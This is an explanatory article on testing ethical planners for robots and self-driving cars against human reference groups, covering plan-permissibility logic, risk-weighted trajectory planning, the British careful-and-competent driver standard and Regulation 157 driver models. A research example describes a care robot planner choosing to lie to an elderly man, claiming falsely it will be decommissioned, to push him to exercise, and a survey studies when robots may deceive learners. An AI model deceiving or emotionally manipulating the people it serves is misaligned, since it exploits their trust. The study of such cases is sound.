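# Comparing a planner's routes with human routes to test whether its decisions are acceptable

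## What ethical planners claim and what a comparison with people can test

An ethical planner is a computer program that weighs moral rules or harms as well as its goal when choosing a course of action. In artificial intelligence, a planner receives a starting state, a goal and a list of available actions, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, usually one that minimizes a quantity such as distance or time. Ethical planners combine planning with machine ethics, a newer field that tries to build moral reasoning into machines. Researchers have proposed them for self-driving cars and for robots that look after people.

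*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes two broad ways to make a machine's decisions ethical. Designers can train a system on data from human decisions, which is the bottom-up approach, or write moral principles into the rules it uses to select an action, which is the top-down approach. A top-down planner can satisfy all its rules and still select routes that no person has ever taken or even seen.

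That gap is why testers compare planners with people. They give the planner and a group of participants the same scenario, which is a fully specified situation with a start, a goal, available actions, known facts and stakes. They record each route and measure how far apart the routes are. They can also show the routes to judges and ask whether they think a machine produced them or whether the decision was acceptable.

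### Planning a delivery

Suppose a small robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a house. The road takes 6 minutes. A short cut across a school playground takes 4 minutes when the playground is empty, but on one trip in ten, children are playing there and the robot has to wait 10 minutes for them to go in. The short cut therefore takes 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 5 minutes on average, so a planner that considers only average travel time will choose it.

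A state fully describes the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot is and whether there are children in the playground. An action takes the robot from one state to another, sometimes with an uncertain outcome, and has a cost, measured here in minutes. The standard mathematical form for such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a cost C(s, a) for taking that action in that state. It also has a start state and either a goal or a horizon, which is the fixed number of steps the planner considers. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

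A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state the robot might find itself in. Its expected cost from a state s is the cost of the next action plus the average cost of everything that may follow:

V(s) = C(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest V at the start.

A route, which technical papers call a trajectory, is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. The difference between a route and a policy matters when comparing planners with people, because one policy can produce different routes. The short-cut policy produces a 4-minute route nine times out of ten and a 14-minute route otherwise. A tester who records a single run by a planner or a person learns little about what either would have done if the children had been there.

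The Markov assumption also matters morally. If the robot breaks a promise early in the trip, the later states don't record it unless the designer made "promise broken" part of the state.

The planner so far has no ethics, but its designer can add some with a constraint, which is a rule against an action, a place or a feature of the situation. A hard constraint removes the forbidden option, while a soft constraint keeps it but adds a penalty. Suppose crossing the playground carries a 3-minute penalty. The short cut then counts as 8 minutes, so the robot keeps to the road, which takes 6. If roadworks add 10 minutes to the road, the robot crosses the playground, because 8 is less than 16. Under a hard constraint it would take the road despite the delay, and if the road closed it would have no permitted route. Neither crossing the playground to save time nor never crossing it is obviously right.

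A planner can also rank values strictly. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) combines a logic for describing events over time with lexicographic preferences, under which a lower-ranked value counts only when the options tie on all higher-ranked values.

### Judging the whole plan

The robot opens the garden gate when it arrives and later drives away. Each action is harmless by itself, but a route in which the robot never closes the gate lets the dog out on to the road. A checker that approves each action separately will approve this route.

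*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) shows how to extend moral judgement from single actions to plans. Judging each step in isolation can be too lax, as in the garden gate example, but it can also be too strict. A utilitarian who judged this way would reject any plan with a step that temporarily makes things worse, even if that step is necessary for a much better end.

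Their method gives every action and every fact a number that is negative for morally bad, zero for neutral and positive for good. The value of a plan's outcome is the sum of the numbers for all the facts that hold at the end. They then define five moral principles for judging whole plans and try them on two thought experiments. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a bridge into its path. In both cases the outcome has a value of 4 if the bystander acts and −4 if not, but the principles lead to different judgments.

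| Principle | A plan is permissible when | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | no action in it is bad in itself | Yes | No |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable outcome has a higher value | Yes | Yes |
| Do no harm | leaving out steps would not have avoided any harm in the outcome | No | No |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm in the outcome served as a means to the goal | Yes | No |
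| Double effect | no action is bad in itself, the goal contains some good and no harm, no harm serves as a means, and the outcome is good on balance | Yes | No |

Pulling the lever has a value of zero in this model, so a check of actions alone finds nothing wrong. The program can link the lever to the one man's death only by working out what would have happened without the pull. To apply the do-no-harm principle to a plan of 20 steps, a program may have to consider every way of deleting some of them, which is over a million combinations. Lindner and colleagues prove that this check and the two checks for harm used as a means are co-NP-complete, which means no fast general method is known for them. The utilitarian check is at least as hard, since it must rule out any better reachable outcome, leaving the deontological check as the only quick one.

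*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes how a person can question a planner's ethical choices. In its example, a robot wants an elderly man called Frank to exercise. It can beg him, or it can exploit his affection by telling him falsely that its owners will decommission it if he stays unhealthy. When the planner chooses the lie, a human moderator can ask about begging. The system then forces the planner to build a plan that includes begging, and explains that the original is impermissible because lying is bad, while the alternative is permissible because begging is not. Both routes in this comparison come from the same planner and moral model. The researchers left user studies for later.

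### A planner that holds several moral theories

Philosophers have not agreed on which moral theory is correct, so a designer who writes one theory into a planner takes a side. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that accepts several theories at once. The designer describes the situation as a Markov decision process and adds the information required to assess an outcome under each theory. The theories share no common measure, since utilitarianism uses amounts of good and harm and deontology uses a record of the duties broken along the way. The designer also ranks the theories. The program then searches for candidate policies, works out the possible outcomes of each and their probabilities, and compares the policies by a procedure called hypothetical retrospection.

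The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised hypothetical retrospection for moral decisions under uncertainty. A decision-maker lists the available actions and traces each one to its possible endpoints, paying particular attention to the probable developments that would be hardest to defend. From each endpoint, the decision-maker looks back and asks whether the choice was sound, given the alternatives and what was known at the time. Kolker and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, illustrate this with Hansson's choice between an apple and a coin toss that may win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing, but can still defend the choice because the chance was a good one. Someone who takes the apple has missed a chance at something far better, so only the coin toss can be defended from every endpoint.

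Hansson calls a failure of this test "negative retrospection", meaning that the reasoning behind the choice was flawed. The term avoids the word "regret" because people regret things they could not have foreseen. If every action leads to negative retrospection in some possible future, the procedure favours the action that remains acceptable in its most probable futures.

One of Hansson's objections to maximising expected utility is that it needs a single scale for everything. Nobody can say how many apples equal a holiday, and going from 1,000 apples to 1,001 does not help. Absolute rules also do badly under uncertainty. A rule that forbids any action with some chance of a violation forbids nearly everything, and if the rule instead uses a probability threshold, people still have to agree on where to set it.

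Kolker and colleagues test the 2025 planner on a case from the machine ethics literature. Someone needs insulin, and the agent must decide whether to steal it for them or wait. In a small two-hour version, stealing has an expected utility of −5. That figure is an average, so quite different combinations of outcomes and probabilities could produce it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the expected utility of −5 for stealing comes from an even chance of losing 10, and that waiting brings the same loss with probability 0.7, for an expected utility of −7. If the agent waits and the loss occurs, a utilitarian looking back would object that the agent chose −7 when −5 was available. If the loss doesn't occur, the utilitarian has no objection. Stealing draws no utilitarian objection in either outcome, because it had the better odds. Under a rule against theft, stealing is objectionable in both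 outcomes and waiting in neither. The agent therefore steals if utilitarianism ranks higher and waits if the rule does. If the two rank equally, waiting is favoured because it avoids negative retrospection in 30% of its futures, while stealing avoids it in none.

The planner's own results have the same sensitivity. In a larger version of the insulin problem, changing the ranks of the theories changed whether the planner chose to steal or wait. The designers intend this, since they leave the choice of theories to the stakeholders in each application. A tester therefore can't say what the planner does about the insulin until someone has fixed the ranks, which should happen before anyone sees what people do.

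The test was entirely computational, so no participant faced the insulin decision and no judge assessed the planner's answer. The 2023 paper claims that hypothetical retrospection produces judgements that "resonate with humans", but it takes this from Hansson's philosophy and demonstrates the program on an imagined autonomous library. The claim may well be true, but neither paper tested it with people.

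### A planner that distributes risk on the road

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, had earlier built a planner for self-driving cars around a different idea. A car in ordinary traffic seldom has to choose who dies. But every lane position and every overtaking manoeuvre shifts a little risk from one road user to another, and a planner does this constantly whether or not its designers thought about it. Their planner repeats four steps as the car moves:

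1. It generates many possible trajectories and calculates a risk for each road user on each of them.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. One test is whether the risk stays below a fixed maximum.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that has any.
4. It carries out the cheapest one for a single time step, then starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. A statistical model fitted to American crash records estimates the harm from mass, speed, angle and area of impact, and treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people inside vehicles. The model deliberately leaves out age, gender and every other personal characteristic. Because the dangers along a trajectory are not independent,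 the planner takes the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole trajectory.

The maximum acceptable risk acts as a hard constraint as long as at least one available trajectory stays within it. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed it, for example, the car stays behind them. If every available trajectory exceeds it, the car may still choose among them, but based on risk alone, not comfort or travel time.

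Within the permitted set, the risk part of the cost is a weighted sum:

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk over all road users, which the paper calls the Bayes principle. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises inequality. J_M depends on the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however improbable, and reflects John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. J_R discounts risk to people who are responsible for it, for instance by breaking traffic rules, but always by less than 100%.

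Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish version, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner left the car about as safe as the selfish one did and put considerably less risk on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. But the total harm to other road users in the simulated crashes was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attribute to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They did not evaluate the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users never reacted to the car. No person drove a scenario or judged a trajectory, and the researchers name user studies as the next step.

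Later work has mostly refined the methods. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) also selects trajectories by comparing their risks, and it improves the prediction network. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) puts the Bayes and equality principles into the cost function of a car that learns by trial and error, and again includes a selfish mode for comparison.

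Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. The 2022 planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's own information. When the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, that information may show that the manoeuvre is safe, but it looks dangerous to the people in the other vehicle, who did not see it coming. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore average two estimates of each risk, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. In 683 simulated scenarios, this collective planner accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the car than an egoistic one and reduced the risk for each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. A purely altruistic planner produced the highest total risk because it put so much on the car. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels,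 because few good models of it exist yet. They cite earlier research to support their description of the resulting behaviour as consistent with human driving, but this experiment, too, had no human drivers or judges.

### How a planner can meet its specification and still go wrong

Simulations and proofs can show that a planner does what its designers specified. People may still find the result unacceptable because the specification, its weights, or the model of the situation is wrong.

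Lindner and colleagues found an error in an earlier formal definition of "means to an end". The definition counted one effect as a means to another if some action in the plan needed the first effect and a later action produced the second. Suppose a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, then serves Bob, then serves Alice. Under the definition, Bob's wanting tea is a means to Alice's having tea, which is absurd. A planner that used this definition to forbid harm as a means would reject innocent plans. Their replacement removes an effect and checks whether the end still comes about. They needed examples and ordinary intuition to see that the old definition was wrong, because the error could not be detected within the formalism.

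Weights are easier to get wrong, since any value gives a working planner. Suppose a car can choose between two trajectories near two cyclists. The first gives the car and one cyclist a risk of 0.01 each and the other cyclist a risk of 0.07, so the average risk is 0.03 and the average difference between pairs is 0.04. The second gives all three a risk of 0.04. If the planner weights the average and the inequality equally, the trajectories cost 0.07 and 0.04, and the car takes the second. If inequality has a tenth of the average's weight, they cost 0.034 and 0.04, and the car takes the first, which puts most of the risk on one cyclist. The choice changes when inequality has a quarter of the average's weight. The planner minimises its cost function correctly in both cases. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example and wrote that the real values should come from a social consensus,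 which is fair, but it means that their results describe one setting among many. Tolksdorf and colleagues also report a dispute over whether some of the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

The model of the situation can also leave out what a person would notice at once. A car that assigns responsibility by traffic rules treats a pedestrian who runs into the road through carelessness the same as one who is running from an attacker, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge. In the Frank example, the verdict depends entirely on two labels, "lying is bad" and "begging is neutral". Someone who thinks that begging a lonely man is also manipulative would reject the plan that the system classifies as permissible, and checking the plan against the model would not reveal the disagreement.

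### Three questions for a comparison

Tests that involve people can expose errors of this kind if the testers know which of three questions they are asking. The first is whether the planner chooses as people do. Testers answer it by measuring the planner's routes against those of a human reference, the group or model of people chosen for the comparison, as researchers have done for moral decisions on a grid. The second is whether judges can tell the planner from a person, which is the idea behind moral Turing tests. The third is whether judges accept the decision as permissible in its situation, even if it was neither the best nor the usual one.

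A planner can choose routes as people do and still choose unacceptable ones, because people sometimes choose badly themselves. Suppose the delivery robot is sent to a hospital where the quickest way to the door runs across the ambulance bay, and 80 out of 100 human couriers cut across it. If the planner also cuts across on 80% of its runs, judges who see its routes mixed with the couriers' routes can do no better than guess which are which. But when the testers ask whether it is acceptable to cross the bay, most judges say no, whoever does it, because an ambulance might arrive at any moment.

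If the planner is given a hard constraint against entering the bay, it goes the long way round every time, which only 20 of the couriers did. It now measures as less human, and judges may soon learn to recognise it because it never enters the bay, yet they approve of what it does. A robot can also match human routes and still be recognisable as a robot. If it takes the same streets as the couriers in the same proportions, but at an exactly constant speed, its routes match theirs on the map, but judges can tell it apart on video.

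Published claims for ethical planners do not always separate resemblance to human driving from acceptability. Tolksdorf and colleagues describe their car's behaviour as consistent with human driving and also as a prerequisite for social acceptance, but each claim needs its own evidence. Geisslinger and colleagues write that human drivers mostly act on instinct and do not reason about risk, and they do not consider this an argument against a car that does. A planner built on that view could fail a test of human-likeness because of the same decisions that meet its designers' standard. Only people judging those decisions could say whether the difference is an improvement.

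## Choosing the people to compare with

The 80 couriers who cut across the ambulance bay were one possible human reference. Suppose the hospital's own porters make the same delivery and 90 out of 100 go the long way round, because they have seen ambulances come in at speed. A planner that crosses on 80% of its runs matches the couriers well and the porters badly. Testers have to decide whose behavior to use as the standard before they collect any routes, because otherwise they can pick the group that makes the planner look best.

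### Five kinds of human reference

| Human reference | At the hospital | What a match with the planner supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | Members of the public making the delivery | The planner does what people commonly do |
| Skilled practitioners | Porters | The planner works to the standard of people who know the job |
| Ethics experts | Moral philosophers | Someone trained in ethics can defend the choice, or a named theory supports it |
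| People affected by the decision | Ambulance crews and patients | Those who bear the risk would choose the same |
| Computed model of a competent person | A program with a careful porter's speed, eyesight and caution | The planner does as well as the model's assumptions require |

Ordinary people are the easiest to recruit, but a sample of them will include some who are careless. Practitioners know about risks that outsiders miss, but they also share the bad habits of their trade. Ethics experts can explain which theory supports a choice, but few have practical experience of the task, such as pushing a trolley through a hospital.

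People affected by a decision know what its effects are like. But they may have little reason to compromise. An ambulance crew, for example, loses nothing when the robot takes a detour. In road transport this group includes almost everyone. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund describes a study in which the consultancy Reed Mobility surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops to find "ethical red lines" for self-driving vehicles.

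A computed model can be run on the same scenario 10,000 times without fatigue affecting the results. But those results depend on numbers somebody chose, so a planner that outperforms the model may not outperform real people.

Any group of people can supply routes, judgments about which routes are acceptable, or both, but the routes people take may conflict with their judgments. For example, a courier who thinks nobody should cross the bay may still cross it when he is late.

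### What ordinary adults and ethics experts answered

Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked two of these groups when they think deception is acceptable, because they wanted to build a robot that can switch between ethical frameworks. In one scenario, an older adult is learning to sort pills, and deception might keep a frustrated learner at the task. The researchers treated this as high-risk because a sorting error can be fatal. In the other scenario, the worst likely outcome is frustration. A child is playing the board game Connect Four, and the opponent can let the child win by playing badly or by allowing the child to cheat.

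In January 2020, the researchers collected 100 valid responses from adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The next month, they invited 30 ethics experts, and 22 responded. The adults answered yes or no based on their own views, which the researchers called "folk morality". The experts answered similar questions under five formal frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and could also answer "uncertain".

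The analysis covered two cases. In the milder one, the older adult and the child had each made one mistake. In the more serious one, the older adult had got half the sorting wrong and the child had lost five games in a row. Both were frustrated in each case. For each case and framework, the researchers tested whether people were more willing to allow deception in one scenario than in the other. These are the p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two scenarios really made no difference:

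| Basis of the answer | One mistake each | Serious difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Folk morality | 0.0553 | below 0.0001 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.2188 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 0.0323 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.03125 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.0078 |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, judgments after a single mistake differed between the scenarios only under the ethics of care. When the difficulties were serious, they differed under folk morality (the views of ordinary adults) and every framework except social justice theory, and in each of these cases the judgments were stricter about deceiving the older adult. So the judgments of ordinary adults and those based on most of the expert frameworks followed the same broad pattern.

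The differences between frameworks are much less secure than they look in the table. The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only people who would allow deception in one scenario but not the other. If the scenarios made no difference, each of these people would be equally likely to lean either way. The probability of six people all leaning the same way would then be 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03125, which is exactly the value for the ethics of care. For five people it would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, the value for Kantian ethics. One expert's answer therefore separates a statistically significant result from a nonsignificant one. The value of 0.25 for social justice theory corresponds to three experts who all leaned the same way, and three experts can never produce a smaller value, so this result is no evidence that social justice theory treats the pill sorter and the child alike.

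The researchers shrank the expert sample further by dropping "uncertain" responses, which made up 22% of the experts' answers on pill sorting and 38% on the game. A tester might have wanted to keep them, because a planner that acts confidently where experts are often unsure is worth examining.

Chen and colleagues did not directly compare the adults with the experts, and a fair comparison would have been hard because an expert who reports what Kantian ethics implies about a lie may personally disagree with Kant. The survey therefore supports a claim such as "this robot is stricter about lying over pills than over board games, as most adults and several moral theories are". It doesn't show what either group would do with a tired, angry man and a tray of tablets in front of them.

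### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law already sets a human reference for self-driving vehicles. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. As the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for whether a human driver is driving safely.

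The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (17 June 2026) contains the draft statement, which sets equivalence with careful and competent drivers as the minimum standard. The paper also lists the three options that the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland considered in their review of the law: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed.

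The choice between "careful" and "average" drivers matters because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A vehicle could beat that average and still drive worse than most sober, attentive people.

The draft has ten principles, based on behaviour such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and interacting safely with other road users. It includes no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The Department argues that for some years deployments in Britain will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met such a target, and that collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. Whether a good average can excuse a bad decision in one situation is a question for the rule for passing.

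Principle 10 is the most relevant to choosing a human reference. If a safety assessment compares a vehicle with human drivers or uses data from them, the data should be representative of comparable locations and circumstances, and sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules.

In practice this means choosing a population before sampling from it. A tester with recordings of 1,000 drivers at a junction in Leicester would first remove the ones who were speeding or texting, then check that the rest still resembled careful drivers in general and were not, say, all retired. The tester would reject recordings from a motorway in Arizona at the outset. The draft does not define how much rule-breaking disqualifies a driver. The threshold could change the reference considerably, because excluding everyone who drives at 31 mph in a 30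 mph zone may leave few people.

According to the consultation paper, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver more concretely in its assessment of automated lane keeping, as one proficient enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Testers could recruit people who meet that requirement.

### Objections to the standard

Much of the criticism reached the government before it published the draft. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 responses to a call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations. Some respondents thought the standard was too low because it seemed to accept the current number of deaths and serious injuries and ignored what machines can do better than people. Others said it had no objective meaning. A third complaint was that comparison with people is the wrong method, because even careful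 drivers have limitations that a machine need not copy. Supporters considered the standard realistic, and some wanted it as a minimum that the government would reassess as the technology improved.

The Department for Transport commissioned workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a village in rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. They talked about frequent crashes and impatient motorists, although some wondered whether they remembered bad driving better than good. A tester who asked only drivers to describe the human reference would get a more favourable description than one who asked non-drivers.

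Most participants came to support the benchmark once they understood that it set a higher standard than average driving. Rural non-drivers objected. One said, "I don't think it should be based on humans and what humans do." When participants discussed road incidents, they tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. This is a problem for testers because people asked to imagine a careful driver may describe someone better than any careful driver whose route the testers could record.

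The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to the government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Industry groups broadly support the draft but want more detail. ITS UK, a transport technology association, asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Clinch and Chamberlayne, describing the law firm Stewarts' response, object that a duty to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users sounds weaker than the standard it is meant to serve.

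The statement is not yet in force. The Department will now analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final text, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, which the technology trade association techUK published after submitting its response. techUK supports the standard but asks for guidance on applying it. In an earlier submission, it had warned that "careful and competent" may mean different things in different countries and driving environments, and that no single metric would suit every vehicle.

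A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems uses the same standard and could come into force in early 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the accompanying guidance, under which manufacturers would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver is. They could compare their system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine the two, with no approach presumed better than another. This flexibility is sensible because manufacturers build very different vehicles, but two of them could both claim to match a careful driver while defining that driver differently.

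### Turning a careful driver into reaction times

United Nations Regulation 157, from 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes it as the first regulation for a system that fully takes over from the human driver for part of a journey. The system must minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could, and regulators defined that driver numerically.

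The regulation includes two computer models to help decide what such a driver could have managed. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes and tests them. Testers simulate the automated car and a model driver in the same traffic situation. If the model driver avoids the crash, the crash was preventable and the automated car should avoid it too. The models cover a car that cuts in from the next lane, a car that moves out of the lane to reveal a slower one, and a car ahead that brakes unexpectedly. The model drivers can respond only by braking.

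For a cut-in, the first model works like this:

1. It ignores the other car while that car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane, because drivers normally wander a little.
2. Once the other car leaves that zone, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, is under 2 seconds.
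4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to a constant 7.6 metres per second squared, which is a hard stop.

Suppose the model is driving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a car doing 20 metres per second cuts in. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so it shrinks by 11.5 metres in the 1.15 seconds before the model brakes, and by about 9.5 metres more while the model slows to the other car's speed. The model therefore avoids a crash if the gap is more than about 21 metres when the other car leaves its zone. An automated car that crashes when the gap is 25 metres has done worse than a careful driver, but the regulation treats a crash at 18 metres as unpreventable because the model crashes too. If the designers had allowed half a second less for the reaction, the limit would drop to 16 metres and the crash at 18 would count against the automated car. Olleja and colleagues point out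 that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the values in this model, although a separate industry document provides some background.

The second model uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of danger instead of a sharp threshold. It checks the other car's position and movement for a developing risk, then brakes in proportion to the threat, gently if it detects the risk early.

Olleja and colleagues compared these models with real drivers using 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each event, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind braked to avoid hitting it. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from video and other sensor data. They then replaced the human driver with each model in simulation, keeping the other car's movements the same.

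| Response compared with the human driver | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

The first model crashed in three cases where an ordinary volunteer had not, which is a poor result for a model meant to represent a competent and careful driver. The second never crashed, but it braked substantially earlier than the volunteers generally did, and the researchers think it may be too sensitive to small sideways movements. They conclude that both need substantial improvement before they belong in a regulation.

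The sample of 38 drivers is small and selective, however. It leaves out distracted drivers and those who swerved, and every driver in it avoided a crash. The events in the original study were also identified partly by signs such as strong braking. A driver who saw the cut-in coming and eased off early might never have appeared in the data, so these drivers may have reacted later than careful drivers usually do. If so, the second model is less overcautious than it looks, and the first is worse than it looks.

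A model fitted to human data may not behave like a human. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a driver model from the literature on each of 3,279 human lane changes, then placed it in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. Anyone who wants to use a model as the benchmark for an ethical planner should first test it against people in the situations where it will be used.

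Even a perfect version of these models would be of limited use for testing ethics. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that the situations in Regulation 157 are ethically straightforward because everyone benefits when the car brakes in time. A model of braking can't be used to judge whether a car should delay its passenger to avoid frightening a cyclist.

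### Whether people are good enough to compare with

The respondents who called human drivers a flawed comparison raised a serious objection that also applies outside driving. People make mistakes, act on reflex and break rules, and a planner that copies them may do the same.

According to the consultation paper, human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. That share is high mostly because people were driving nearly all the vehicles, and it does not show how often a careful driver makes a mistake. Testers can also avoid many errors by choosing their participants, which is the aim of Principle 10, which specifies drivers who are unimpaired and not distracted.

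The drivers in the 38 near-crashes had little time to think and reacted by reflex, so how hard they braked shouldn't be taken as a moral view. Their routes are good evidence about skill, but for evidence about moral choice, testers need to use scenarios that give people time to consider the options, or ask for a verdict afterwards, as Chen and colleagues did with their questions about deception.

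Deciding whether to include drivers who break traffic rules is harder, because breaking a rule is sometimes right. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, about a car stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The car's passenger had an important meeting, and double yellow lines prohibited crossing into the other lane, which was empty. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule, depending on the context. If a tester kept only drivers who never cross such a line, the data would not show this flexibility, and a planner that waited behind the cyclist for ten minutes would match the human routes.

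Each time testers exclude a kind of conduct from the human reference, they make a moral judgement, and the remaining routes fit that judgement because the others were removed. With enough exclusions, the test compares the planner with the testers' own opinions. It is safer to record everyone's routes, publish the exclusions and report whether the planner's result changes when the excluded routes are put back.

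Even careful people who have time to think can agree on something wrong, and a larger sample won't fix that. A human reference can still be useful if testers treat it as a minimum rather than the ideal, as in the British draft. One driver in the Leicester workshops said that "careful and competent is where it starts from". Testers can require a car to be at least as safe as a careful driver without assuming that a car can't be safer.

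A minimum standard only works where people agree on what counts as better. On the road, fewer and milder collisions are better, so people can agree when a planner exceeds the human standard. There is no such scale for the pill-sorting robot. If a patient nurse occasionally tells a white lie to keep a frustrated man at the task, and the robot never lies but loses his attention, a Kantian and a utilitarian may disagree about which did better. Testers can't apply a standard like "at least as ethical as a nurse" until they say which acts fall short of it.

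People can also suggest actions that the designers overlooked. Suppose the designers gave the pill-sorting robot two options, false praise or blunt correction, and the testers put 40 care workers in the same position. If 25 of them suggest a cup of tea and another try in half an hour, the designers learn that their list should have included a break. They can add one without treating care workers as moral authorities, and then ask judges whether the robot should have suggested it.

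## Setting up the same situation for people and planner, and recording human routes

The delivery planner crosses the playground because it puts the probability of children being there at 0.1, so the short cut is quicker on average than the 6-minute road. Suppose the testers give 40 couriers the same map but say only that children "sometimes" play there, so the couriers have to guess the probability. If it is p, the short cut takes 4 + 10p minutes on average, which is more than 6 when p is above 0.2. A courier who guesses 0.25 will take the road just to save time, but the results will make people look more concerned about the children than the planner is.

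### What has to match

The probability is one of eight conditions that testers should match before they compare any routes.

| Condition | A mismatch in the delivery test | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The couriers' map shows an alley that the planner's map lacks | Reluctance to cross a playground |
| Goal | The planner minimises minutes, but the couriers hear only "deliver the parcel" | Putting safety above speed |
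| Actions | The couriers can ask a teacher to let them through, but the planner can only cross or stay out | Courtesy |
| Information | The couriers see a photograph of small children, but the planner receives "obstacle present" | Affection for children |
| Probabilities | The planner uses 0.1, but the couriers hear "sometimes" | Caution on the children's behalf |
| Time limit | The couriers have 4 seconds to choose, but the planner compares every option | Lack of principle |
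| Practice | The couriers are on their first trip and miss the turning | Respect for the playground |
| Stakes | Lateness costs the couriers nothing, but every minute adds to the planner's cost | Generosity |

The people and the planner can receive the same information in different formats. Few couriers could use a table of transition probabilities, but they can understand that children were at the playground on 2 of the last 20 trips, and asking them about it before the test will show whether they did. Equal time limits can also be unfair, because a program may compare thousands of routes in the time a person needs to find the playground on the map.

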